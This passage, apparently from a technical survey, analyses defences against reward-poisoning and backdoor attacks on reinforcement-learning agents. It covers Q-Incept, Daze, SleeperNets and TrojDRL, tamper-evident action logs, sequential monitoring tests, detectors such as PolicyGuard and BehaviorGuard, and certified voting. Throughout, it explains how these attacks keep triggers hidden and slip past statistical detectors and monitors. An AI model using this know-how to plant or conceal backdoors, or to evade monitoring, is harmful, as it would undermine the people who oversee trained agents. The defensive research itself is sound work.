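*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) treats detectability as a constraint on the attacker. Its attacks alter the observations of an already trained agent, so they are not backdoors and don't involve rewards, but the same constraint applies to any data.

The limit depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If α is the false-alarm rate and m the missed-detection rate, then for every possible test

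$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{1-m} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{m} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{attacked})$$

When the divergence is zero, no test can beat guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained attackers to do as much damage as possible while keeping the divergence below a chosen limit. They trained a detector on unattacked episodes and used a CUSUM rule with a 3% false-alarm rate. Across CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, it caught earlier attacks nearly 100% of the time but very rarely caught the new ones. Ten people who watched videos of the two simplest tasks also had trouble telling the new attacks from normal behaviour.

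Avoiding detection made the attack less damaging. In a one-step example, the victim's expected return was 1 without an attack, 0 under an unrestricted attack and 1/6 under an attack with zero divergence.

For rewards with normal noise, changing one reward by Δ adds Δ²/(2σ²) to the divergence. A test with 5% false alarms and 20% missed detections needs a total divergence of at least 1.34. If each change is half a standard deviation, reaching that total takes at least 11 altered records, while the simple average needs 25. Under normal noise, minimising the total squared change over the records also minimises the divergence, which gives the minimal-distortion attack a statistical justification. Zhang and colleagues' objective, however, adds up changes over state-action pairs rather than records.

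A reward-only backdoor can't reach zero divergence if the agent estimates values accurately. To make the target action look best, the attacker has to change the average reward of some state-action pairs. This changes the reward distribution for those pairs, and collecting more records of them always makes the change easier to detect. This limit doesn't apply to attacks that work through something other than rewards, such as Daze.

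The agent also has to learn from the same noisy rewards that the defender examines. If the attacker's bonus is so small that a defender who knows where to look can't detect it in 1,000 triggered records, an agent with only those records can't reliably learn from it either. But training automatically searches for features that predict reward, so the agent may find the sticker when the defender has not. This suggests an untested defense, which is to train a second reward model on the suspect buffer and look for features that affect its predictions but not the trusted model's.

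### A possible trace of Q-Incept

Q-Incept might be detectable from its correction of the previous reward. The correction is −γ times the later change, so two neighbouring residuals from a trusted reward model should have opposite signs. This is an inference from the attack's algorithm, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker raises a reward from 0.3 to 1. The residual on that step is +0.7. The attacker should then lower the previous reward by 0.63, for example from 0.8 to 0.17, which leaves a residual of −0.63. To look for this pattern, the defender can multiply each residual by the one before it and average the products. If honest residuals are independent, the average should be close to zero. Altered pairs make it negative, whether the attacker raised or lowered the later reward.

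This test could detect changes that almost cancel in a simple average. With γ = 0.99, noise of 0.5, changes of 1 and 0.3% of steps altered, averaging the products needs about 44,000 records for 80% power, while averaging the residuals needs about 1.7 billion. The advantage shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller, because the product depends on the square of their size, Δ. With noise of 1 and changes of 0.5, even the product test needs about 11 million records.

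The trace disappears when Rathbun and colleagues' published algorithm cuts off the correction at the limit of the range, as it usually would in a game where most rewards are already 0. The bonuses then no longer cancel, so with noise of 1 and changes of 0.5, a simple average of the residuals could detect them in about 2.7 million records. A defender would probably want to test for both the trace and a shift in the average.

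Unpoisoned rewards can produce the same pattern. If the warehouse robot earns a reward for each metre of progress and its position comes from a noisy sensor, an error that makes one step look too long makes the next look too short. Neighbouring residuals then have a correlation of −0.5 even without an attack. The defender therefore has to measure the normal correlation on trusted data and look for a departure from it. The relabelled actions complicate this further because the reward model predicts the reward for an action the agent never took.

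### What researchers have tested

Zhang and colleagues left anomaly detection to future work, and nobody seems to have published a test of it against their attack by October 2026. Recent defences mostly examine the agent after training. *PolicyGuard* (2026) assumes no access to the training process and tries to identify states that activate a backdoor. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) also detects trigger activations while the agent runs. Neither evaluates recorded rewards, so their results can't show whether residual tests work.

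The closest measurements come from image generation. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors on poisoned preference pairs, pairs of images labeled to show which one people supposedly preferred. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that flagged pairs whose preferred image received an unusually low score from a reward model caught only 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. Another, which flagged pairs whose preferred image scored unusually low compared with its rival, caught only 4.5%.

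The scores still contained some information. Given a random poisoned pair and a random clean pair, the two detectors ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious 65.7% and 67.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If poisoning had simply shifted normally distributed scores, a detector that ranked pairs correctly 67.0% of the time would have caught about 15% of the poisoned pairs at that false-alarm rate. The poisoned scores therefore seem to differ from clean ones mostly in the middle of the range, where a threshold for extreme values can't detect them. Averaging the scores of a group of suspect pairs might reveal the difference, if the defender could find the right group.

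## What can action logs reveal?

An action log is a record of the actions an agent chose or executed. During training, a defender can compare the log with the training buffer to check whether the agent is learning from actions that were actually taken. After deployment, the defender can monitor the log for unusual behaviour. An attack that changes only rewards passes the training comparison, but the behaviour it plants may still appear in the deployment log.

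### Comparing the log with the training buffer

Suppose that the warehouse robot goes forward at step 812 of a training run, and an attacker later changes the stored action to "drive off the dock". If the robot's motor controller logged *forward* for step 812, the two records disagree. The defender counts such disagreements:

$$m = \sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[a_t^{\text{log}} \ne a_t^{\text{buffer}}\big]$$

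If the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, m should be zero in an untampered run, so the defender needs neither a reward function nor a threshold. As with the range rule, a single mismatch means tampering or a bug.

The comparison is most useful against Q-Incept, which relabels successful steps with the target action. Rathbun and colleagues found that in most tasks the attack changed the action on about half of the steps it poisoned. On CAGE-2, the share started at about half and rose to about 87% by the end of training. They suggest it rose because good and bad actions differ more in value on that task, and the agent becomes very likely to pick the good ones, which the attack relabels.

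At β = 0.3%, changing half of the poisoned steps means changing 0.15% of all steps. In a 15-million-step run on Q\*bert, that is about 22,500 mismatches. Comparing every step would expose them and would cost very little, since a log with one byte per action takes up only 15 megabytes. If the defender checks random steps instead, the number needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch is

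$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0015)} \approx 2{,}000$$

| Task and poisoning rate | Share of poisoned steps with a changed action | Share of all steps changed | Random checks for a 95% chance of one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert, β = 0.3% | 50% | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| Q\*bert, β = 0.03% | 50% (assumed) | 0.015% | 20,000 |
| CAGE-2, β = 1%, early in the attack | 50% | 0.5% | 600 |
| CAGE-2, β = 1%, end of training | 87% | 0.87% | 340 |

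These are calculations from the published rates. Nobody seems to have published a test of the comparison itself.

The defender has to compare the action log with the data the learning algorithm trains on, because the version of Q-Incept for DQN changes records only after the algorithm has drawn them from the buffer. Each batch is a random mixture of old steps, so each record needs an identifier, such as an episode and step number, to match it to its log entry.

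Mismatches can also occur without an attack. A robot's policy may output a motor command of 1.3 when the motor accepts at most 1.0, and many programs store the 1.3. Some Atari setups randomly repeat the previous action to make the game less predictable, so the game executes an action the agent didn't choose. The defender can avoid false alarms by logging both the action the agent chose and the one the environment executed. Logging both also helps against the stronger version of TrojDRL, which overrides the agent's choice before the environment executes it.

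### Making the log hard to alter

An attacker who can edit the training buffer could also edit a log on the same machine, so the log should come from somewhere else, such as the robot's motor controller or a separate computer that runs the simulator.

The recorder can make later changes evident with a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a standard function H calculates from any piece of data. Changing the data even slightly gives a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. The recorder calculates each new hash from the latest action and the previous hash:

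$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, t,\, a_t)$$

If an attacker changes the logged action at step 812, the hashes for that step and every later step no longer match. The attacker could recalculate all of them, so the recorder can regularly send the latest hash to a machine the attacker can't reach. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes, however long the log is. Alternatively, the motor controller can sign each hash with a secret key that never leaves the controller.

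Where and when the recorder hashes a record matters more than the type of hash. A hash proves that the record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that it was true then. Q-Incept edits actions after the episode has finished, so a hash sent off the machine before the edit covers the real actions. But if an attacker replaced an action before the recorder hashed it, the false record would have a valid hash.

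If the simulator's computer calculates the reward, the recorder can include it in the same hash. Any later change to the reward would then break the match, even a change of 0.01 that keeps the reward in range. This check would catch the small changes of a minimal-distortion attack without a copy of the reward function or any statistics. It would miss rewards that were already false when the recorder hashed them. Like the action comparison, it seems to be untested against reinforcement-learning backdoors.

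### Checking actions against their results

A defender without an independent log can check whether each stored action could have led to the next recorded state. If one record shows the robot driving off the dock, but the next shows it one cell closer to the packing station, one of the records is wrong.

If the simulator is deterministic, the defender can restore a saved state, apply the logged action and compare the outcome with the logged next state. Replaying one step at a time keeps small rounding differences from building up. The defender needs the simulator's full saved state, because a camera image may not show how fast objects are moving.

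Replaying the logged actions can also reveal the trigger. In their Atari tests, Rathbun and colleagues used a 6×6 checkerboard in the corner of the screen as the trigger. The real game never draws this checkerboard, so subtracting the replayed image from the stored one would leave only the checkerboard. The same subtraction should work against TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which also add a trigger to observations.

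A physical robot can't repeat a step exactly, so the defender would need a model trained on trusted data. The model could predict the next state from the action, or infer the action from the states before and after it. Attackers have already built models that infer actions. In the SCAB attack by Liu and colleagues, the supplied opponent infers the learning agent's moves from changes in what it observes.

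Suppose a defender's model is wrong on 0.5% of honest steps. On the 15-million-step Q\*bert run, it would flag about 75,000 honest steps along with the 22,500 altered ones, so roughly one flag in four would be correct. The defender could then check which actions the flagged records contain. All the altered records contain the target action, while the model's errors on honest steps would probably be spread over several actions.

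Neither replay nor a model can detect a relabelled action that has the same effect as the real one. For example, when a robot is pressed against a wall, going forward and waiting lead to the same next state.

### Finding Daze's disturbed steps

Comparing the action log with the buffer does not detect Daze, an attack in which a malicious simulator punishes the agent for ignoring the trigger. The simulator does the tampering after it receives the agent's commands, so both records contain those commands correctly. The defender has to check transitions instead.

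In Hopper, the simulator replaced the agent's actions with random ones on 0.3% of training steps, or about 6,000 of 2 million. In four Atari games the share was between 0.12% and 0.23%, and across all nine tasks it was at most 2.3%. The share generally falls during training as the agent learns to respond to the trigger, so the early records are the best place to look for replaced actions.

The 0.3% share of random steps leaves out the frozen steps that follow the target action. The simulator needs the frozen steps because it can't determine what the agent would have done without the trigger. At β = 1%, the trigger appeared on about 20,000 steps in Hopper. Each time the agent didn't take the target action, at least one random step followed, so this happened at most 6,000 times. The agent therefore took the target action at least 14,000 times, and frozen steps made up at least 0.7% of training,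 more than twice the share of random steps.

Frozen steps may be easy to find. Hopper's observations list joint positions and speeds, which a moving robot will hardly ever repeat exactly from one step to the next. A defender could search for consecutive observations that are identical except for one small part, and the part that differs would show them the trigger. This follows from the published algorithm, but nobody seems to have tried it, and a simulator that adds noise to every observation would hide the exact match.

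*Beware Untrusted Simulators* predicts that detection will be very difficult, mainly because Daze's disturbances resemble domain randomisation, the variation that developers deliberately add to simulators. The paper shows Daze's altered depth images next to an image imitating a faulty sensor, with zero readings across part of the picture. The physical depth camera used in the paper produced similar errors near bright objects. A developer who expects such faults in the training data may therefore not question the altered images.

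The paper also argues that the results of modern robot training are hard to scan because it often runs hundreds or thousands of simulations at once. That is true for a person watching them, but an automatic test could benefit from the extra data, because more training produces more disturbed steps to count.

Unlike Daze, honest randomisation doesn't depend on whether the agent obeyed a trigger. In Q\*bert, 0.12% of 15 million steps is 18,000, or about 2,250 bursts of eight random actions. If the agent chose each of the game's six actions equally often, honest random bursts would follow the target action about 375 times, whereas Daze's bursts never follow it. A defender who could identify the start of each burst would only have to look for an action that never precedes one. The paper calls for techniques that look for such correlations while keeping false alarms low, but leaves developing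 them to future work.

The defender needs an independent simulator to identify the bursts. Replaying the run in the malicious simulator with the same random seed would reproduce the same random actions, so every transition would match. A prediction model trained on the malicious simulator's output would also learn to treat the disturbed steps as normal. Even two untampered simulators will model friction and collisions slightly differently, so the defender has to measure how much their results differ first and flag only larger differences.

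### When the action log is truthful

The main limit of training logs is that an attack that changes only rewards leaves every recorded action accurate. Under the minimal-distortion attack, the action log matches the buffer, and each action is consistent with the next state. SCAB also passes both checks because the supplied opponent makes only real moves. In both cases, a perfect action log shows only that the attacker didn't falsify actions.

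Protecting the log is still worthwhile, because in-range reward changes alone often can't close the value gap.

An accurate log also shows the agent's behavior changing as it learns the backdoor. If an attacker rewards the robot for waiting in front of yellow stickers, the robot will wait there more often as training continues. A defender could notice the increase by grouping log entries by whether the robot saw a yellow sticker, but would first have to think of checking for them.

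### Monitoring actions in deployment

However the attacker planted it, a backdoor has to change what the agent does when the trigger appears. A defender can look for that change with a sequential likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each action, the test adds the logarithm of how much more likely that action is for a triggered agent than for a normal one:

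$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_{\text{triggered}}(a_t)}{p_{\text{normal}}(a_t)}$$

If the robot normally waits on 5% of steps and the trigger makes waiting certain, each wait adds ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, of evidence (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). The defender raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Four waits give 12.0 nats and five give 15.0, so the fifth wait sets off the alarm. If the defender's probabilities are correct, a normal agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever setting it off.

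A triggered agent will occasionally take an action other than the target action. A test that gave the target action a probability of 100% would then permanently rule out the backdoor, so the test uses 99%. Each wait still adds about 3.0 nats of evidence for the backdoor, and any other action subtracts about 4.6.

The one-in-a-million figure applies to a test that starts only once. A deployed robot may first see the trigger after months of work, when ordinary actions have pushed the total far below zero. The defender therefore must reset the total to zero whenever it turns negative, as in CUSUM, and each reset creates another opportunity for a false alarm. If a robot waits at random on 5% of steps, five waits in a row happen about once every 3.4 million steps. At ten decisions a second, that causes a false alarm about every four days.

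The number of actions needed depends heavily on how common the target action normally is.

| Normal probability of the target action | Evidence per occurrence (nats) | Occurrences in a row before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 3 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 5 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 132 |

These figures assume that normal actions are independent, which they rarely are. A robot that stops for a pedestrian may wait for 50 steps in a row, even if it waits on only 5% of steps overall. The defender can reduce this problem by using the normal probability for the current situation, such as 95% for waiting when someone is in the way. That probability has to come from a trusted source, such as a separately trained policy. The suspect agent's own probabilities are unsuitable because, when the trigger is present, it assigns the target action a probability close to 1.

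The test misses a single harmful action, such as driving off the loading dock. If a normal agent takes that action with 5% probability, it adds 3.0 nats, far below the threshold. To raise an alarm after one action at the same threshold, the defender would have to know that a normal agent takes it less than once in a million steps. Establishing that with 95% confidence requires about 3 million clean steps in which the action never occurs. For actions this dangerous, a fixed rule that stops the motors near the edge of the dock would be safer than a statistical test.

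In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the trigger visibly changed how physical robots moved. With the trigger in view, the Intersection robot accelerated forward and almost never turned. The Waiter robot drove forward with or without the trigger, so a monitor that recorded only its forward speed would have missed the backdoor. Its turning speed revealed the backdoor, because the robot turned almost exclusively left when triggered but otherwise varied its turns to balance the ball and reach the table. Two recorded runs per task are too few to estimate how often a monitor would raise false alarms.

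### What tested monitors achieve

*PolicyGuard* scores each state and action by how unfamiliar they are. The defender first collects 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The uncertainty is higher for behaviour that doesn't resemble the clean episodes. The model needs whole episodes, but a monitor has to decide before the episode ends. *PolicyGuard* therefore completes the unfinished episode with endings from many clean ones and averages the resulting uncertainties, leaving out the extremes.

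It is one of the few detectors that researchers have tested against Q-Incept.

| Game | Triggered steps caught | False alarms on normal steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 75.3% | 10.1% | 0.843 |
| Breakout | 79.6% | 9.7% | 0.864 |

AUROC is the chance that a random triggered step scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is equal to guessing. The AUROC values are good, but a 10% false-alarm rate would give a robot making ten decisions a second about one false alarm every second, which is far too many. If one step in a thousand were triggered, about one flag in 135 in Pong would be correct.

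The defender can do better by waiting for several flags before raising an alarm. With the Pong rates, requiring six flags in ten steps would catch about 93% of ten-step activations and flag about 0.016% of normal ten-step windows. At ten decisions a second, this rule would still raise a false alarm roughly every two hours. These estimates are based on independent flags at each step, but *PolicyGuard*'s scores are not independent because each one depends on the whole episode so far.

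*PolicyGuard* doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Its tests include backdoors that involve no poisoned training, only a separate rule that takes over when the trigger appears. Several detectors that search for triggers or test altered inputs did no better than guessing against these backdoors, while *PolicyGuard*'s average AUROC was 0.868 for visual triggers. This suggests that *PolicyGuard* could also detect a backdoor planted with small reward changes, although it has no published test against the minimal-distortion attack. That attack's triggers are rare natural states, and the behaviour of an agent without a backdoor could also look unfamiliar in those states.

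The paper also tested attackers who knew about the detector, in two competitive games. These attackers chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones to keep the agent's uncertainty at its usual level. At poisoning rates up to 40%, the agent didn't learn the backdoor. Above 40% it did, but it played much worse without the trigger and its uncertainty rose well above normal. This is encouraging, but the attackers wanted the agent to lose the whole game, which takes a large change in behaviour. An attacker who needs only one well-timed action might still succeed.

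*BehaviorGuard* monitors the probabilities that the policy gives to each action, so it can notice a change before the agent acts on it. For each action k, it compares the current probability with the mean and standard deviation from clean runs:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose the warehouse robot normally gives *wait* a probability of 5% and *forward* 95%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A step with *wait* at 10% has a drift of 1, while a triggered step with *wait* at 100% has a drift of 361. But a step where the robot waits for a pedestrian also has a drift of 361, because the formula doesn't account for the situation.

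*BehaviorGuard* sets its threshold so that 5% of clean steps exceed it, and intervenes only after five such steps in a row. It then replaces the agent's action half of the time with the action most common at the same point in clean runs. Its AUROC was above 0.90 on Atari games. *BehaviorGuard* also reports a test against an attack with bounded reward changes, modelled on the work of Rathbun and colleagues. The test measured how much of the lost performance each defence recovered, with 1 meaning a full return to the clean level. *BehaviorGuard* scored 1.09, compared with 0.72 and 0.64 for two defences that try to reconstruct the trigger.

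This repair probably works better in Atari games than it would in a warehouse. Atari games are nearly identical from one run to the next, so the most common action at step 300 is often reasonable. In a warehouse where people and boxes move around, the most common action at a given step could be dangerous. *BehaviorGuard* is also less reliable on isolated deviations than on sustained ones, and its paper leaves for future work the case of attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

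In competitive games, a backdoor can instead make an agent's behaviour less varied. Normal agents in these games vary their behaviour a lot in response to opponents, but the backdoored ones in the *BehaviorGuard* tests were unusually consistent. A monitor that looks only for increased variation would miss them.

An attacker can also choose a harmful goal that the agent reaches through ordinary actions. *TMT* (2026), which studies backdoor detection for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, describes attacks in which every movement looks plausible but the robot pursues an object or goal the user didn't ask for. If the warehouse robot takes a parcel to the wrong packing station, it still drives, turns and stops as usual. To catch the error, the defender would have to compare the robot's destination with its instructions. *TMT* adds that unfamiliar tasks can make a normal robot's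 behaviour look unusual, so a monitor trained on old tasks may raise alarms about new ones.

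## Can training tolerate poisoned rewards without detecting them?

Some training methods are designed to learn a good policy even though a share of the rewards may be false. Most of their guarantees limit how much average return the agent can lose, which is little help against a backdoor that barely lowers return while its trigger is absent. A few methods provide guarantees for individual actions instead, but only when far fewer records are altered than in published attacks.

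### Exploiting the attacker's thrift

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic assume an attacker who makes the smallest total squared change to the reward function that lets a chosen policy, π†, beat every other policy's score (its expected return multiplied by 1 − γ) by at least ε. Because the attacker changes no more than necessary, any rival action whose reward they had to lower ends up exactly ε behind. The defender can look for these exact gaps and use them to infer what the original rewards could have been.

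The defender sees only the altered reward function R̂. They consider every true reward function R that the attacker could have turned into R̂, and choose the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \text{score}(\pi, R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{R} = \text{attack}(R, \pi^\dagger, \epsilon)$$

Suppose the warehouse robot makes a single decision, and the attacker wants waiting to appear better than going forward by 0.1. Going forward is truly worth 0.6 more than waiting, so the attacker has to shift the difference between them by 0.7. The smallest change that does this is split equally between the two actions.

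| Action | True reward | Altered reward | True rewards the defender considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 + x |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 − x |
| Reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here x can be any number from zero upwards. If the robot waits with probability p and goes forward with probability q, its true score is

$$0.75p + 0.65q + x(q - p)$$

If p is larger than q, a large enough x makes this score arbitrarily bad, so the defender needs q to be at least p. The best choice is to take each action half of the time, which scores 0.7 for any x. The best possible score is 1, and an undefended robot would always wait and score 0.4, so the defence cuts the loss from 0.6 to 0.3.

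Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's true score is never lower than its score under the altered rewards, which the defender can calculate. They also prove that no defence can promise to cut the loss by much more than half in every task. In their four-state example, the attacker's policy has a true score of −0.42, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The figure's caption attaches the −0.42 to the altered rewards, apparently by mistake, since the defence would then have lowered the score.)

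The comparison with the attacker's policy depends on a further condition, which holds when actions have little influence on the next state. Without that condition, the defended policy can be worse than the attacker's policy by any amount, even though the guarantee on the defended policy's score still holds.

### When the attacker is less predictable

The defender rarely knows the attacker's margin, so they assume an upper limit. If the real margin is above the limit, the defence returns the attacker's policy. In the example, suppose the defender assumes a margin of at most 0.2 and the attacker uses 0.3. Waiting then appears to be worth 0.85 and going forward 0.55. The defender finds no rival policy within 0.2 of waiting, concludes that the rewards are unpoisoned, and has the robot wait. The attacker needs a total squared change of 0.405 instead of 0.245, which is hardly a deterrent.

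Setting the limit very high also has a drawback, because the defender then suspects poisoning whenever an action is truly second best. If the rewards of 0.75 and 0.65 were genuine, the robot would needlessly take the worse action half of the time.

Noise also weakens the method, which flags actions as suspicious when their gaps are nearly identical, within a default tolerance of 0.0001. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the defence missed some of these actions and its score fell, although it still beat having no defence. A tolerance of 0.1 helped with the noise but could lower the score when there was none. The method also needs a short list of states with known transition probabilities. It took 1.8 seconds for 100 states, and the researchers left extending it to neural networks for future work.

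The closest match to this attacker among the backdoor attacks is the minimal-distortion attack. But Zhang and colleagues set the margin on the value of an action in each state, whereas the defence measures it on the score of the whole policy. The two are related by how often the agent visits the state:

$$\text{margin in score} = \text{share of time in the state} \times \text{margin in value}$$

A value margin of 0.1 is therefore a score margin of 0.001 in a state that takes up 1% of the agent's time, and 0.00001 in one that takes up 0.01%. The defence uses only the smallest margin to find rivals, so it would probably have an effect only in the rarest state. Even if that state is a triggered one, the other triggered states would be unprotected. It should be possible to give the defence a separate margin for each state, because the attacker's condition is still linear in the rewards, but nobody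 seems to have published such a version.

Even a reworked defence would leave much of the backdoor in place. With one suspicious rival, the robot would still take the target action about half the time. If a yellow sticker stays in view for five decisions, the robot has a 97% chance of taking the target action at least once, which is enough to drive it off the loading dock.

The defence could also hurt ordinary behaviour. Going forward is normally worth 0.9 to the robot and waiting 0.81. An attacker with a margin of 0.1 would widen this gap from 0.09 to 0.1 while planting a backdoor somewhere else. The defender would see a gap of exactly 0.1, could not tell how small the change was, and would slow the robot down in a corridor with no sticker in it.

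### Budgets for corruption

Corruption-robust algorithms don't need to know what the attacker wants. They assume only that the total change has some limit, C. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* defines it for reward changes as

$$C = \sum_{\text{episodes}}\ \sum_{\text{steps}} \big|r - \hat{r}\big|$$

Because C is the plain sum of the reward changes, many tiny changes can use up more of a corruption budget than a few large ones.

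For an online learner, the guarantee limits regret over the whole of training. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the task, the aim is a bound like

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \sqrt{K} + C$$

where K is the number of episodes. The square root is the usual cost of learning without an attacker, and the attacker adds only an amount proportional to the corruption.

Ordinary algorithms can do much worse. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that a standard optimistic method that fits all records with equal weight has regret at least on the order of C√K in some problems, capped at K. With K = 1,000,000 episodes and C = 100, this lower bound is about 100,000, compared with regret of about 1,100 for an algorithm that meets the bound above.

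The remedy is to trust a record less when the algorithm knows little about the situation it describes. A few false rewards can badly distort an estimate that rests on little data. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) does this for fixed datasets. For each record i it calculates an uncertainty uᵢ, which measures how far two candidate functions can disagree about that record relative to their disagreement on all the data. The record's weight is then

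$$w_i = \frac{1}{\max(1,\ u_i/\kappa)}$$

where κ sets how uncertain a record must be to lose weight. Because the weights affect the uncertainties, the algorithm recalculates both until they settle. The resulting margin of error grows roughly as κC + √(ln N), where N measures how many functions the algorithm can choose from. A small enough κ cancels most of the corruption. Offline guarantees then use this margin to limit suboptimality, the shortfall of the final policy's return from the best possible.

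A simple case suggests that this weighting doesn't suppress a backdoor, even though triggered states are rare and so get less weight. Suppose the robot has 1,000 records of waiting in front of a yellow sticker, all with an extra reward of 0.1, and a million records of going forward in an empty corridor. With κ = 0.01 and light regularisation, each corridor record keeps its full weight and each sticker record gets a weight of about 0.1. But every sticker reward is 0.1 too high, so their weighted average is too. The weighting does keep the sticker records from distorting what the robot learns about the corridor, but this helps the attacker because it protects benign return.

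The weighting could help more when some triggered records have unpoisoned rewards, or when an offline algorithm is pessimistic and avoids actions whose value is uncertain. Whether pessimism would steer the agent away from the target action depends on how uncertain the other actions in the same state are, and those actions are just as rare in the data.

The defender also usually doesn't know the corruption budget C. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, a 2026 paper on sellers who learn what price to charge, proves that not knowing the budget worsens the achievable guarantee if that guarantee must hold with high probability. The proof relies on the fact that a cautious learner seldom tries the actions that would reveal the corruption. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but the same tension between caution and exploration exists there.

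### A good return can hide a working backdoor

A backdoor that always works lowers the score by about p × g, where p is the share of time that the agent spends in triggered states and g is the average value gap there. Suppose the trigger is a sticker that appears on one step in 100,000, and driving off the dock has a value gap of 0.9. The backdoor then lowers the score by 0.000009, so a robot can have it and still meet a guarantee that its score is within 1% of the best possible. If triggers never appear in normal operation, the robot can meet even a guarantee of a perfect score.

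The benign returns that Rathbun and colleagues measured under in-range rewards make the same point. All of these agents trained at β = 0.3%.

| Game | Attack | Attack success rate | Benign return | Standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Q-Incept | 100% | 18,381 | 882 |
| Q\*bert | SleeperNets | 55.6% | 16,840 | 1,982 |
| Q\*bert | TrojDRL | 22.5% | 17,617 | 909 |
| Frogger | Q-Incept | 100% | 392.3 | 37.4 |
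| Frogger | SleeperNets | 0% | 366.5 | 50.9 |
| Frogger | TrojDRL | 4.4% | 366.3 | 33.9 |

An owner who chose the Frogger agent with the best return would have picked the one with a perfect backdoor. But the differences in return are small compared with the spread between runs, and in Pacman the order was reversed, so return is practically useless for telling whether the backdoor works.

Regret counts the triggered steps during training, but a regret bound that allows for a loss of C still cannot rule out the following backdoor, however good the algorithm is. Suppose the attacker adds a bonus to the reward each time the agent takes the target action in a triggered state. The bonus has to exceed the value gap g, so after n such steps C is more than n × g. The agent has lost n × g in reward by taking the target action, which is less than the loss the bound allows.

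An attacker who penalises the other actions changes the reward only when the agent takes one of them, so C can be much smaller than the loss. A robust algorithm has a real chance of resisting this attack, because it can keep trying the other actions until the attacker exceeds the budget, but it can't make every task safe. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* describes an attack of this kind on whole policies. It proves that, in a vulnerable task, the attack can control any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, with a total change that also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Robust training increases the total change the attack needs, but that total may still be within the attacker's budget.

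Could a guarantee concentrate on the bad episodes instead of the average? *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) tries something close to this. It learns from people's comparisons of behaviour, some of which an attacker has flipped, and maximises the average return over only the worst share q of episodes. In simulations with four kinds of attack, uncertainty weighting consistently reduced regret compared with an unweighted version of the same method. Its bound has the form

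$$\text{regret} \lesssim \sqrt{K/q} + C/q$$

With q = 1%, the corruption term is 100 times as large as C. If only one in 100,000 episodes is triggered, the defender would need a q of about 0.00001 to focus on those episodes. With a million episodes and C = 100, the corruption term would then be ten million, which is more than the maximum possible total regret if each episode's return lies between 0 and 1. If the trigger never appears in training without the attacker's help, even the worst unpoisoned episodes contain no information about it.

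### Voting among separately trained policies

A defender who cares about particular actions needs a guarantee that covers them. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to offer one that can be computed for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, or trajectories. The defender uses a hash to assign each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups, trains a separate sub-policy on each group, and lets the sub-policies vote on every action. Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote on each action.

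If the winning action has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the vote survives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where t is 1 if the winner would lose a tie and 0 otherwise. The division by two is there because each switched vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. Suppose that the sub-policies vote 38 to 12 for going forward. After 12 switches the count is 26 to 24, and after 13 it is 25 to 25. If ties go against the winner, the vote survives 12 changes.

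Wu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as two changes, since the original leaves one group and its replacement can land in another. Tolerating 12 changes may therefore mean tolerating only six rewritten trajectories. If the attacker alters only rewards, a defender could assign trajectories to groups by hashing only their observations. A rewritten trajectory would then stay in its group, and the vote should tolerate 12 of them.

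Both figures are far smaller than those in the published attacks. At β = 0.3% over 15 million steps, Q-Incept poisons 45,000 steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the poisoned steps are spread at random, about 14,300 of the 15,000 trajectories contain at least one. Packing the poisoned steps as tightly as possible would still take 45 trajectories. Using more groups wouldn't solve this, because a unanimous vote can withstand changes to only slightly less than half of the groups. Certifying against 14,300 altered trajectories would therefore take at least 28,600 groups, nearly twice the number of trajectories.

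Q-Incept is also an online attack, and the certificate doesn't cover online attacks. When an agent collects its own data, an altered reward changes its behaviour and therefore the data it records later, so the effect is no longer limited to one group.

### What a vote certifies

The certificate covers any change to a trajectory, so relabelled actions and inserted triggers count the same as altered rewards. Wu and colleagues warn that it doesn't cover tampering with the training algorithm, and it doesn't cover tampering with the finished sub-policies either.

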